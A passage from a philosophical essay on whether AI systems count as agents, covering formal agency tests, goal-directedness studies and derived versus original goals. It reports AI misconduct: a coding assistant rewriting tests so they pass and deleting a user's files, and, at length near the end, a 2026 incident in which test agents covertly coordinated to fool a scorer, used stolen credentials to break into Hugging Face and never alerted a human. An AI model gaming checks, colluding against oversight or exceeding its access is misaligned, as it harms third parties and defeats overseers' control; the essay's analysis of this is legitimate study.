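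Tools also let a system check what it says. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) points out that a simple chatbot can't check whether a pot is full of water, and suggests that we can be less cautious about the word "belief" as a system gains cameras and the ability to act. The coding assistant can run the forty tests and read the results. But this candidate has more makers than the weights do. One company may have trained the model and another written the harness, and the user may have added some of the notes.

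### When a group is more than a crowd

Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit have argued that a group of people, such as a court or a company, can be an agent in its own right. Their argument starts from a voting problem called the *discursive dilemma*. Suppose three instances of the coding assistant review a new piece of code. They will release it only if it is secure and does what the user asked.

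| | Is it secure? | Does it do what the user asked? | Are both true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instance 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Instance 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each instance's opinions are consistent, but the majority opinions contradict one another. List and Pettit proved that any rule for combining opinions can produce such contradictions if it accepts every consistent set of opinions, gives all members equal weight, and decides every question by the same method, using only the votes on that question.

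A group that wants to be consistent therefore has to give something up. It could vote only on the first two questions and work out the third from the results. It would then release the code, against the judgement of two of its three members. If instances 2 and 3 had instead answered "no" to everything, one member in three would still think "both are true", but the group would not release the code. So the members' views on that question alone don't determine the group's view, although their views on all the questions taken together still do.

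To meet this standard, a group of instances needs a shared record of its conclusions and a way to deal with contradictions. Its members also have to act on the group's conclusion when their own differs. If instance 2 helps to release the code because the record shows that the group approved it, the group's view explains an action that instance 2's own view does not. A thousand copies that rewrite tests for a thousand users on the same day are a crowd, since their shared weights explain why they act alike. Sending messages isn't enough to make them a group, because people in a crowd can also communicate. Copies of one model that read the same material will mostly agree, so the group's view will seldom differ from its members' unless they have different information or jobs.

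Meeting the standard still doesn't make a group an agent. A few lines of ordinary code could apply the voting rule to the three answers and produce something other than a simple tally, but nobody would say the code wanted anything. If the makers wrote the rule, the group's consistency is also their work. If the instances had noticed the contradiction and agreed on a rule themselves, that would be a better sign that the group was separate from its makers.

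### Keeping to one candidate

People often cite one candidate's behaviour to argue that an AI system is an agent, and facts about another candidate to argue that it is separate from its makers. Someone might say that the coding assistant is an agent because, in one session, it got round every obstacle to a passing report, and that it is separate because nobody chose its weights. The first observation concerns an instance with tools, whose behaviour also depends on a harness and instructions that people did choose. The second concerns the weights, which pursue nothing when nobody is running them. Together, these observations don't show that any one candidate is both an agent and separate from its makers.

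A company can make the same mistake in reverse. It might say that its model has no aims, because the weights produce contradictory behaviour in different conversations, and conclude that the session in which the assistant deleted a customer's files had no aim either.

For a single case of rewritten tests, the natural candidate for the agent is the instance together with its tools. It read the request, ran the tests, changed three of them and wrote the report, and it ends when the session does. Whether it is separate from its makers has to be judged for that same instance and its tools, taking into account the user's wording and the harness that let it edit the test files.

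If the makers find the same test-editing trick in thousands of sessions, no single instance can explain the pattern, because each runs without information about the others. The persona or the weights would be a better candidate for the agent. On Marks and colleagues' account, training that rewarded edited tests would have taught the model that its Assistant is the sort of character who cuts corners. But if the trick appears only in one customer's project, someone should read the memory file first. An earlier session may have recorded that editing the tests is acceptable in that project, in which case the candidate has to include the memory file.

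## Testing whether it behaves as an agent or as a device

If the coding assistant rewrites tests only out of habit, it is better to think of it as a device, a system that responds to its inputs in a regular way and has no significant aims. A single session of rewritten tests could result from either habit or an aim. Choosing between these explanations requires a standard for when to explain a system's behavior by its aims, and then some experiments.

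### Dennett's three stances

The usual standard comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the *physical stance*, a person predicts its behavior from its materials and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, she assumes it will do what its designer built it to do. Someone who sets an alarm clock for seven expects it to ring at seven, whether it contains springs or a chip. From the *intentional stance*, she attributes beliefs and desires to the system and expects it to act rationally on them.

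There are three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. An engineer could in principle follow the current through every chip. A programmer could read the code and find that the machine looks six moves ahead and adds up the pieces. An opponent assumes that it wants to win and can see her undefended queen, so she expects to lose the queen. She doesn't need to know how the machine works, but the programmer, unlike her, can predict that it will fall for a trap seven moves deep.

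The intentional stance helps less with simpler things. We can say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, believes it is at 18, and therefore turns on the heating. But "if the room is colder than the setting, turn on the heating" is just as short and gives the same predictions. For this reason, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, place the thermostat on a "knife edge" between agent and device. A stone is much better described as a device, because someone who says that a thrown stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws give directly.

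Dennett held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is by definition an intentional system. Many people object that this makes agency depend on the observer. Someone playing against a chess computer needs the intentional stance to predict it, but its programmer may not, even though the machine is the same.

### The stance as evidence

List keeps Dennett's test of whether the intentional stance explains a system well, but he treats success as evidence that the system really is an agent, not as what makes it one. The success of explanations that mention gravity is likewise evidence that gravity exists. On this view, observers can be wrong, and there could be an agent that nobody has yet managed to explain as one.

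List uses the idea to assess whether a system has free will, for which he sets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency:** the system acts towards goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs and desires are the difference-making causes of what it does.

Only the first condition defines an agent, but List argues that anything that meets it also meets the second. To explain a vote by the voter's preferences, we have to assume she could have voted for another party. The third condition distinguishes a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker, whose intentions didn't cause it.

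List adds a rule to keep these conditions from being too easy to meet: we should treat a system as a choice-making agent only if doing so is "explanatorily clearly superior" to not doing so. The thermostat fails this test, and List thinks the chess computer does too, because we can describe it as a function that takes each position to the next one.

That seems wrong for a strong program. The function would be unusable if written out position by position, and the short way to state it, "play the move with the highest score", reintroduces the goal. List partly concedes this in a footnote. Orseau and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about a similar case, the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. An old-fashioned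 chess program has a short description from the design stance, which even predicts its blunders, but a trained network usually has no such description.

List also suggests that it is reasonable to conclude that a system is an agent when it is too complex for any other explanation to be practical. But complexity alone can't be enough, because nobody can predict next month's weather from physics either, and attributing desires to the weather doesn't help predict it.

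### Scoring the two explanations

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison into a calculation. The observer writes down a set of agent hypotheses, each with a different goal, and a set of device hypotheses, each with a different rule for reacting to inputs. Every hypothesis gives a probability for each action the system might take next. Multiplying the probabilities of the actions it did take shows how well that hypothesis predicted the whole sequence. The observer then averages the results within each set. If agent and device were equally likely at the start,

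probability of an agent = A / (A + D)

where A is the average for the agent hypotheses and D is the average for the device hypotheses.

Suppose a system on a grid with 16 marked objects takes ten steps to the right, straight towards one of them. Under each of 16 agent hypotheses, one per object, the system steps towards that object 90 percent of the time. For the object on the right, the probability of all ten steps is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. The other 15 objects lie in other directions, so their hypotheses add almost nothing to A, which is therefore about 0.35/16, or 0.02.

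The device hypotheses are four fixed rules, such as "always step right", which are also 90 percent reliable. Only one of them fits, so D is about 0.35/4, or 0.09, and the probability that the system is an agent is 0.2. A device is the more probable explanation, even though the system went straight to an object, because one rule out of four was more likely to fit by luck than one goal out of 16.

Now the experimenter moves the object directly above the system, and the system takes ten steps up. The goal that explained the first ten steps also explains these, but under "always step right" each upward step had only about a 3 percent chance, so the chance of ten in a row is around two in a million billion.

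Someone defending the device explanation could switch to a two-part rule, such as "ten steps right, then ten steps up". There are 4 × 4 = 16 such rules, so the one that fits gets a sixteenth of the score, as the goal does, and the two explanations tie. If the experimenter moves the object again and the system follows, the device explanation needs a three-part rule, which is one of 64. The goal is still one of 16, so the agent explanation now scores four times as high, and each further move the system follows multiplies that ratio by four.

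However, the rule "step towards that object" is a reaction, like the thermostat's, and on an open grid it would predict the same steps as the goal. Adding a wall would distinguish the two explanations, because a system that is trying to reach the object will walk away from it to get round the wall.

In their own experiments, Orseau and colleagues used a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices could react only to the square in front of them and their own last move, which still allows more than a hundred trillion fixed rules. They steered the system along various paths and calculated scores, which work out at these odds:

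| Path | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | About 100,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route still counts as an agent's because that balloon was hard to reach. The random path shows a limitation of the calculation, which classifies every system as an agent or a device, even when neither explanation fits.

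The verdict also depends on which hypotheses the observer considers. On one path, the system headed towards one balloon and then turned towards another. The observer strongly favoured the device explanation when it considered only agents with fixed goals, but overwhelmingly favoured the agent explanation once it allowed for agents that occasionally switch goals. "Work out the best way to the balloon and take it" is also a rule for turning inputs into actions, so an observer that counts every possible program as a device counts every agent as one too. Orseau and colleagues suggest separating the two by penalising programs that need a lot of computing time.

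A developer can compare a few hypotheses about a language model, though nobody can list them all. Suppose she tells the coding assistant about hidden tests. She assumes that a habit would lead it to edit the visible tests 90 percent of the time, while an aim to pass would lead it to repair the program 90 percent of the time. If it repaired the program in eight of ten sessions, the results would favour the aim over the habit by about 530,000 to 1.

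Such large odds are weaker evidence than they seem, because they compare only two hypotheses. Perhaps the words "hidden tests" triggered a different habit that the assistant picked up from text about careful programmers. The developer could test this by leaving the words out and letting the assistant discover the hidden tests in a configuration file.

### Changing what the actions do

The other formal test uses this kind of experiment. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. A firm will raise its prices if it learns that its customers care less about price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe does not grow when somebody widens the pipe, so it isn't an agent.

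Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. The experimenter then moves the cheese to the left nine times out of ten and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse is an agent that wants cheese, it switches to left. It should also switch if the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so bad that it slides the wrong way three times in four.

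The method can also separate what a system wants from what it uses as a means. The mouse cares about the ice only because the ice affects where the mouse ends up, and it cares where it ends up only because of the cheese. If the experimenter makes the cheese appear at random, regardless of where the mouse goes, the mouse should stop responding to changes in the ice. If it still adjusts to land on the right-hand square, it wants the square. A developer could similarly find out whether the coding assistant wants a passing report or the user's approval by making approval independent of the report.

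Kenton and colleagues make two criticisms of the earlier test. It is of little use for a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because no explanation is shorter than the choice itself. It can also misclassify a lucky rock as an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does. Moving the object on the grid largely answers the second criticism, and a researcher could intervene as Kenton and colleagues recommend and then score the results as Orseau and colleagues do.

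But the tests disagree about some systems. If an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. So by the second test the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with its designers is, because they would have built it differently if they had known about the heater. The second test gives the same result for most programs that learn by reinforcement and then stop learning, because only the training process adapts to a changed world. AlphaGo's move-proposing network, which Orseau and colleagues would describe as wanting to win, would presumably keep playing the same moves if the rules changed so that the smaller territory won.

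Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. If a system qualifies as an agent only when we count its makers as part of it, we haven't shown that it is an agent separate from them.

A language model's weights are fixed too, but an instance can still act differently after reading that its situation has changed. It can therefore pass or fail the test on its own. A pass is stronger evidence than a failure, because an instance that carries on as before may not have understood what changed.

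### How hard language models try

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose asking whether a system's behaviour is close to optimal for many rewards, each given in only a few situations. The restriction to a few situations matters because almost any behaviour is optimal for some elaborate enough reward. They tested this definition in small artificial environments and only explored how it might apply to large language models.

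Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate trying from ability. A model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. They define

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model was given up to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure each one as often as it liked, though every measurement had some error. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose that when measuring is its only job, a model measures accurately enough to build towers averaging 17 centimetres. If the towers it actually builds average 16 centimetres, its goal-directedness is (16 − 15)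 / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

Most of the models scored below 1 on some tasks. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Adding "really go for it" to Gemini 2.0 Flash's instructions helped, but not nearly enough to close the gap. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, so the score seems to measure something fairly stable about each model.

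Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025 and left out models that reason at length before answering, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. They are also weak evidence for or against agency. The makers may have trained a low-scoring model to be brief, in which case it was balancing two goals, as an employee might balance finishing a task against getting home. A route planner that always finds the shortest route would presumably score 1, but it would still be a device under List's rule.

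Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran something closer to the grid test. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model from OpenAI, a text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The model made more mistakes in mazes that were larger or had more walls. But when the researchers rotated the maze, reflected it or swapped the start with the goal, its performance showed no statistically significant change. A system that relied on a habit such as "go right when unsure" should have done worse on some of these versions.

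Some mazes also contained a key. When the key opened a door that blocked the way, the model fetched it and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken steps were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key 67 percent of the time.

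Collecting the useless key looks like a habit interfering with a goal, perhaps because keys in stories and games are nearly always worth having. It might also be caution, since the instructions had explained what keys and doors do, and a person in an unfamiliar maze might take the key just in case. Moving the key further and further out of the way would help to distinguish the two, because a cautious system should stop collecting it once the detour gets too long.

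Arghal and colleagues also recovered a rough map of the maze from inside the model, including approximate positions for the model and the goal. The model's steps were broadly consistent with that map. This affects how we should score mistakes, because a step that is wrong in the real maze may be sensible in the maze as the model represents it.

### Finding the next step inside a model

If a system has a goal, the same goal should lead to different actions in different surroundings. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for an internal state that works this way in Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly available coding model. They gave it lists of two to four small jobs, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome, and had it write code for each job in turn. They picked out 122 of the model's attention heads, which bring in information from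 earlier in the text, that seemed to carry information about the next job.

To find out what information these heads carried, the researchers added the heads' output to a second run of the same model and asked it what operation was under way. With output taken three tokens before the code for an operation began, the answer matched what the model went on to write in more than 90 percent of cases. They also inserted the heads' output from a Python program into an unfinished C++ program, and the model then wrote C++ code for the same operation in up to 96 percent of trials. These figures are somewhat high because another language model judged the matches and gave credit for partial ones.

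Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the list of jobs, compares it with the code so far and works out what remains, so it does not seem to hold on to the goal as a person might. When they changed what the heads read from the list halfway through a job, the model switched to a different job. But the model still managed most jobs when the researchers cut the 122 heads off from the text, and got much worse only when they cut off 250.

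Calling this state a goal is a stretch, because it resembles a cook's knowledge of the next step in a recipe more than a desire for dinner. Sen Sharma and colleagues also mention that models of this size don't reliably persist when they meet obstacles, and persistence is something a desire would help explain. Still, unlike a fixed habit of typing certain characters, the state comes before the action and produces different code in different languages.

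### Whether a model's preferences are consistent

An agent's preferences should also be consistent. If a model picks A over B and B over C, but then picks C over A, no ranking can explain its choices. Choosing by coin toss would produce a circle like this in a quarter of all sets of three options, on average, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices are circular. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and looked for a set of values that would explain the choices. They conclude that the models have coherent, emergent value systems that don't just repeat biases in the training data.

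Coherence is necessary for this kind of explanation, but it isn't enough for agency. A supermarket's price list ranks every pair of products consistently, yet it has no preferences. Choosing between imaginary outcomes also has no consequences for the model. The evidence would be more convincing if the same values predicted what the model did when given tools and a long task.

Critics object that a model's answers may depend on the wording of the question. More generally, List says that a model may answer different users or prompts inconsistently, in which case its answers don't reflect stable beliefs or desires. For example, a model might choose to save a library over a park when the question mentions lives improved, but choose the park when it mentions money spent. The values it assigns to libraries and parks in one questionnaire would then explain little beyond its answers to that questionnaire.

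An agent's choices can depend somewhat on wording, since people's do too. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people preferred one response to an epidemic when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and the other when the same outcomes were described as deaths. We still explain people by their preferences because those preferences predict so much else. List cites the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question, because an accurate picture of the world could well help a model predict text. It makes sense to treat preferences the same way. A researcher can rephrase the choices, reverse their order and allow "no preference" as an answer, then check how much of the ranking stays the same.

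### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Even with perfect experiments, two observers could disagree about whether a system is an agent. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from a standard definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to them. They argue that checking any of these requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle, and they call the full set of choices a reference frame.

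Choosing where to draw a system's boundary is the same problem as choosing which candidate to test for agency. To judge whether a system is the source of its actions, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues, who admit that the result of their test depends on which variables the researcher includes. If she leaves the cheese out of her description of the mouse, she will conclude from the test that the mouse wants the right-hand square.

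Goals are even less constrained. If a system gets zero reward whatever it does, every possible behaviour is optimal. We could also say that a rock has the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock, and its behaviour would fit that goal. Observers can also disagree about adaptation. When the coding assistant reads about the hidden tests and starts repairing the program, one observer may say that it has changed its behaviour, while another may say that it has applied the same fixed rule to a different text.

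Abel and colleagues are right that somebody has to make these choices, but they go too far in calling them arbitrary. The speed of a train also depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but everyone who measures from the platform gets the same answer. Some frames are also more useful than others. Attributing a goal to the rock lets us predict only that it will remain a rock, while attributing a desire for cheese to the mouse lets us predict what it will do when the ice gets worse. Abel and colleagues themselves mention predictive and explanatory power as a possible way to choose a frame.

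A further problem is that people use the word "agent" so broadly that calling a product an agent tells us little about how it behaves. List quotes a leading textbook that describes AI as the study of agents that receive percepts from their environment and perform actions. A thermostat arguably does both. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) mentions a survey of 1,000 developers of business AI in which 99 percent said they were exploring or building AI agents.

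Chai and Railton would replace the yes-or-no question with a profile of seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees: representing its surroundings, pursuing goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning from results, and doing all this without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any of them. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. A grain of sand in a current might follow the same path, but it would not change course to avoid a threat. A robot vacuum cleaner maps a room and starts up when it detects dust. The larva and the vacuum cleaner both rank low on the profile, but Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that they are agents of a limited sort.

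On such a profile, an instance of the coding assistant would rate fairly high for representation and planning. It can also learn from a failed test, at least within a session. Its independence depends on how often the user steps in and what the surrounding software lets it do. Chai and Railton observe that today's AI systems choose their own plans and sub-goals, but their operators still set most of the final goals.

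## Asking whether its goals are its own or its makers'

Even a system that makes its own plans may be working towards an end that somebody else chose, just as a courier plans a route to an address the customer chose. If other people chose all of an AI system's goals, the system could pass all the tests for agency and still have no goals apart from those of the people who made or instructed it.

### The argument that AI goals are only derived

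Philosophers call the way one thing can be about another *intentionality*. Dennett's examples in Philosophy Now's *Minds and Machines* include a map of Dublin, which is about the streets there, and his own thoughts, which were about the answer he was giving. To many people, the thoughts seem to have a meaning of their own, while the map gets its meaning from the people who draw and read it. If damp left the same lines on a wall and nobody ever noticed them, they would not be a map.

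John Searle applied this distinction to computers. In 1980 he imagined a man who knows no Chinese, shut in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese characters to pass out in reply to those that come in. People outside get sensible answers, but the man understands none of them. Searle thought a computer was in the same position and that any meaning in its symbols came from the people who program and use it. On this view, a chess computer's aim of winning really belongs to people. Samuel likewise held that a machine's apparent intentions are its programmer's intentions or are derived from them.

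Some people add that a machine's sub-goals mean nothing apart from the human aims they serve. The coding assistant's step of opening a test file, for example, makes sense only because somebody wants the tests to pass. But nearly all sub-goals depend on a further goal in this way, so this can't tell us whose final goal it is. Buying a train ticket makes no sense apart from wanting to travel, whoever is travelling. A harder objection to answer is that an agent must care about something, so that events can go well or badly *for it*.

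Dennett described a clear case of a derived goal. An American vending machine checks each coin's weight, size and metal, and accepts US quarters. It makes a mistake if it accepts a Panamanian quarter-balboa, which American mints struck from the same stock as quarters. If the machine is then shipped to Panama, it still accepts both coins, but now the quarter-balboa is the right coin and accepting a US quarter is a mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so whether its goal is to detect quarters or quarter-balboas depends entirely on what people use it for.

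### Dennett's survival robot

Dennett used a more elaborate machine to argue that people are in the same position as the vending machine. Suppose a woman wants to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to lie in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for some four hundred years. Her grandchildren will be dead long before then, and she can't assume later descendants will take an interest in her. She could build a fixed installation somewhere with plenty of water and sunlight, but it couldn't move if somebody decided to build a motorway there. So she builds a giant robot and has herself frozen inside.

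She will be unconscious, so she can't steer the robot. It will have to find energy, notice danger, and make new plans when things change. Other people may have built similar robots, and hers will have to compete with them for supplies or judge when an alliance would help. It will work out further goals from its main one, some of which may take a century to carry out and some of which may be bad ideas. Another robot might persuade it to stop protecting her and serve a different cause.

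On Searle's view, none of this planning is really the robot's, and its only purpose is the one its maker gave it. Dennett replied that its maker has the same kind of history. On Richard Dawkins's gene's-eye view, living things are survival machines for their genes. Genes can't see a predator coming, so natural selection produced bodies with brains that can, and those brains form goals that sometimes go against the genes, as when people decide not to have children. If the robot's goals are only its maker's because its design serves her, then her goals are only her genes' because her design serves them, even though genes don't literally want anything.

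Dennett concluded that nobody has original goals in Searle's sense. He thought that we discover a creature's goals by working out what its parts are for and how it behaves, and that if two interpretations fit equally well, no deeper fact decides between them. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls being dumbfounded that philosophers dismissed the comparison as too radical, even though the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

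### What a defender of original goals can answer

A defender can accept the biology and still deny that it makes anyone's goals less their own, because a purpose can be derived only from something that has one, and natural selection has none. The robot's purposes trace back to a woman who wanted to see the future. Since hers trace back to natural selection, they are original. Searle similarly held that the heart pumps blood but that people add the idea that pumping is what it is *for*.

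Dennett acknowledged this difference between the two histories. But relying on it has an odd consequence. If an engineer planned one robot and a blind search through millions of random designs produced an identical one, only the second would have goals of its own, even if the two behaved the same way for four centuries. A language model falls somewhere between these two robots. Its makers chose what to score, whereas nobody makes that choice in natural selection, but they did not design the resulting weights.

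Fred Dretske suggested that a machine could not have original meanings when it left the factory, but might acquire them by learning from its surroundings. Jerry Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between the time when a state is still acquiring its meaning and the time when it can be mistaken. Language models have something like that line, because their makers stop training and fix the weights. That weakens Fodor's objection, but it doesn't show that the goals a model has learned are its own, since its makers also chose its training.

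I think the defender does better to drop the argument about ancestry and return to the one about caring. Thirst is bad for the woman, whatever her genes are like, but it is not obvious that running out of fuel is bad for the robot. Dennett's comparison doesn't answer this, because it concerns only where goals come from. But "caring" can mean two things. If it means that some outcomes feel bad, it requires consciousness, and watching the robot won't show whether it cares. If it means that a system keeps pursuing something and gives up other things to get it, the robot cares, and some AI systems might too.

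Another practical difference between the robot and the vending machine is that the vending machine's goal changes when a new owner wants something else from it. The robot would go on looking for fuel to keep the capsule cold until somebody rebuilt it, even if the woman died in her capsule or sold the robot to somebody who wanted a bulldozer. Her wishes explain how it got that goal, but the goal no longer depends on them. Similarly, hardly anyone would say that a girl's aim of keeping her promises still belongs to the father who taught her to keep them.

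An AI system's goals are not merely people's goals just because they came from people. It is more useful to look at cases where the system pursues something its makers did not want.

### Goals that training produces and nobody chose

Training can give an AI system a goal its makers didn't intend, even if no one makes an obvious mistake. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) points out that training searches for a network that scores well, and that this network may itself search for ways to achieve a goal, which may differ from the one its makers scored. Suppose they reward a robot for clean floors, and it learns to collect as much dust as possible. In an ordinary room, the two goals lead to the same behaviour, so both earn the same score. In a room with potted plants, the robot may vacuum up the soil.

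Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that current methods will give very capable systems strange goals that nobody chose or could have predicted from the training. One of their main comparisons is with evolution, which favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food and so left people with a taste for sweetness. People now satisfy that taste with sucralose, which provides no energy. Someone who knew only what natural selection had favoured would have struggled to predict sucralose.

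Quintin Pope objected in 2023 to comparing training with evolution. Natural selection acts on genes, which set up a brain and its ways of learning. A person's particular goals then develop over a lifetime of experience that selection doesn't supervise. Training adjusts a network's weights directly, so it is more like a person's lifetime of learning than like evolution.

Evolution and AI training differ in other ways too. Natural selection needs many generations to respond to artificial sweeteners, while a company that catches its model pursuing the wrong thing can retrain it. Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness to value, but a language model is trained on an enormous amount of text about what people want.

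These are good reasons not to treat evolution as a forecast. It is a single case, so we can infer little from it about how often training goes wrong or how badly. But the basic problem Hubinger and colleagues describe remains, because closer supervision helps only if the intended and unintended goals produce different scores. The makers could watch the dust-collecting robot constantly and see nothing wrong until it met a plant.

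Small experiments have produced this kind of failure. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a program that had learned to play a video game with a coin always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often avoided the obstacles skillfully but ran past the coin to the end. It had learned something other than what the researchers wanted, although "go to the end" may have been closer to a habit than a goal.

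### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger case came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. ("Agent" here has its industry meaning of a running model with tools, whether or not it has goals.) Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, a research nonprofit, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

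OpenAI had given the agents tasks from a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Under the instructions, it would fail if it got in any other way. The test's designers estimate that about 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, which means many agents had impossible tasks.

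OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 of them used it. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. But they believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way. They began a joint effort to fool the scorer, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's scorer did not check how they got the flags, so the ones they already had would have passed.

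Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to be attacking mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The order of events supports this, since agents that could already produce flags had little need to steal them. The agents' written reasoning also supports it. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 showed interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. Many had more than one motive.

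Those counts are less reliable than they look, because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did the classifying, and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI dictated the terms of the inquiry, and Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning.

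Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and carried on. Another decided that it was looking at malicious activity and stayed out altogether. A few refused only particular steps. One would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering (tricking people to get past security). The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human.

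### Obedience or initiative

An article in Social Europe describes all this as obedience. It defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and proposes testing for it by asking whether the system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. It argues that the agents failed this test because, despite their extraordinary skill, they stuck to the goals people had given them even when the tasks were absurd. Real agents, in its view, would have questioned the tasks, and would have broken out to be free rather than to get a better score.

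That assumes that a real agent would want freedom. Most people do, but a system with very different goals might not. The author also warns that if we call these systems agents, we may excuse the people who run them. That could be a reason to choose words carefully, but it isn't evidence about whether the systems are agents.

A bigger problem with calling the agents too obedient is that they broke OpenAI's instruction to use one weakness and no other. They did so to get a passing score, which was supposed to show that they had followed the instruction. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

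The author could reply that people also set up the scoring, so the agents were still serving a human goal. But if an "assigned" goal includes anything the scoring happens to reward, a system trained by scoring could hardly ever count as disobedient, whatever it did to the people who trained it.

Ethan Mollick, in his newsletter One Useful Thing, finds initiative in the same events. He defines agency as the initiative to act, and argues that such systems can take a goal, plan, change the plan when it fails, and coordinate with others without being asked. He doesn't claim that they want things as people do. The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because Mollick uses "agency" for choosing how to reach a goal, while the author in Social Europe uses it for choosing the goal itself.

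The help agents gave one another is harder to fit into either reading, because it often did not advance the helper's own task. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own result so that others could learn from them. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, who was struck by this "rational sacrifice". It also quotes David Rein of METR, who thought OpenAI's infrastructure had contained "a complex mini-society of AIs".

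The Social Europe article replies that such systems routinely start and stop copies of themselves, and that these models had been trained to coordinate. An OpenAI researcher also suggested to the METR team that training in collaboration might explain the behaviour, but the team did not investigate that possibility.

The agents also often gave up less than the word "sacrifice" suggests. Several of those that took these risks believed the scorer would fail them anyway. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments deleted its own version minutes before submitting its task because it judged the risk to its result too high.

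That makes it less likely that the agents valued the group above everything else. But if training taught them to help other agents, it gave them an aim that was not in OpenAI's instructions and that, in this case, conflicted with what OpenAI wanted.

### What the refusals do to the refusal test

The agent that stayed out of the attack gave an ethical reason for declining, which is awkward for the author's test. The author replies that the same models refused in some runs and joined in others, which suggests "just statistical variation" rather than a principled position.

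Variation alone doesn't show that. A nurse might refuse to falsify a chart on Monday and give in on Friday after a double shift, but she still refused on Monday. The agents had also read different messages, so they may have had different reasons to join or stay out. The author also says that what matters is whether one *can* refuse, not whether one does, and by that standard even one refusal on principle would be enough.

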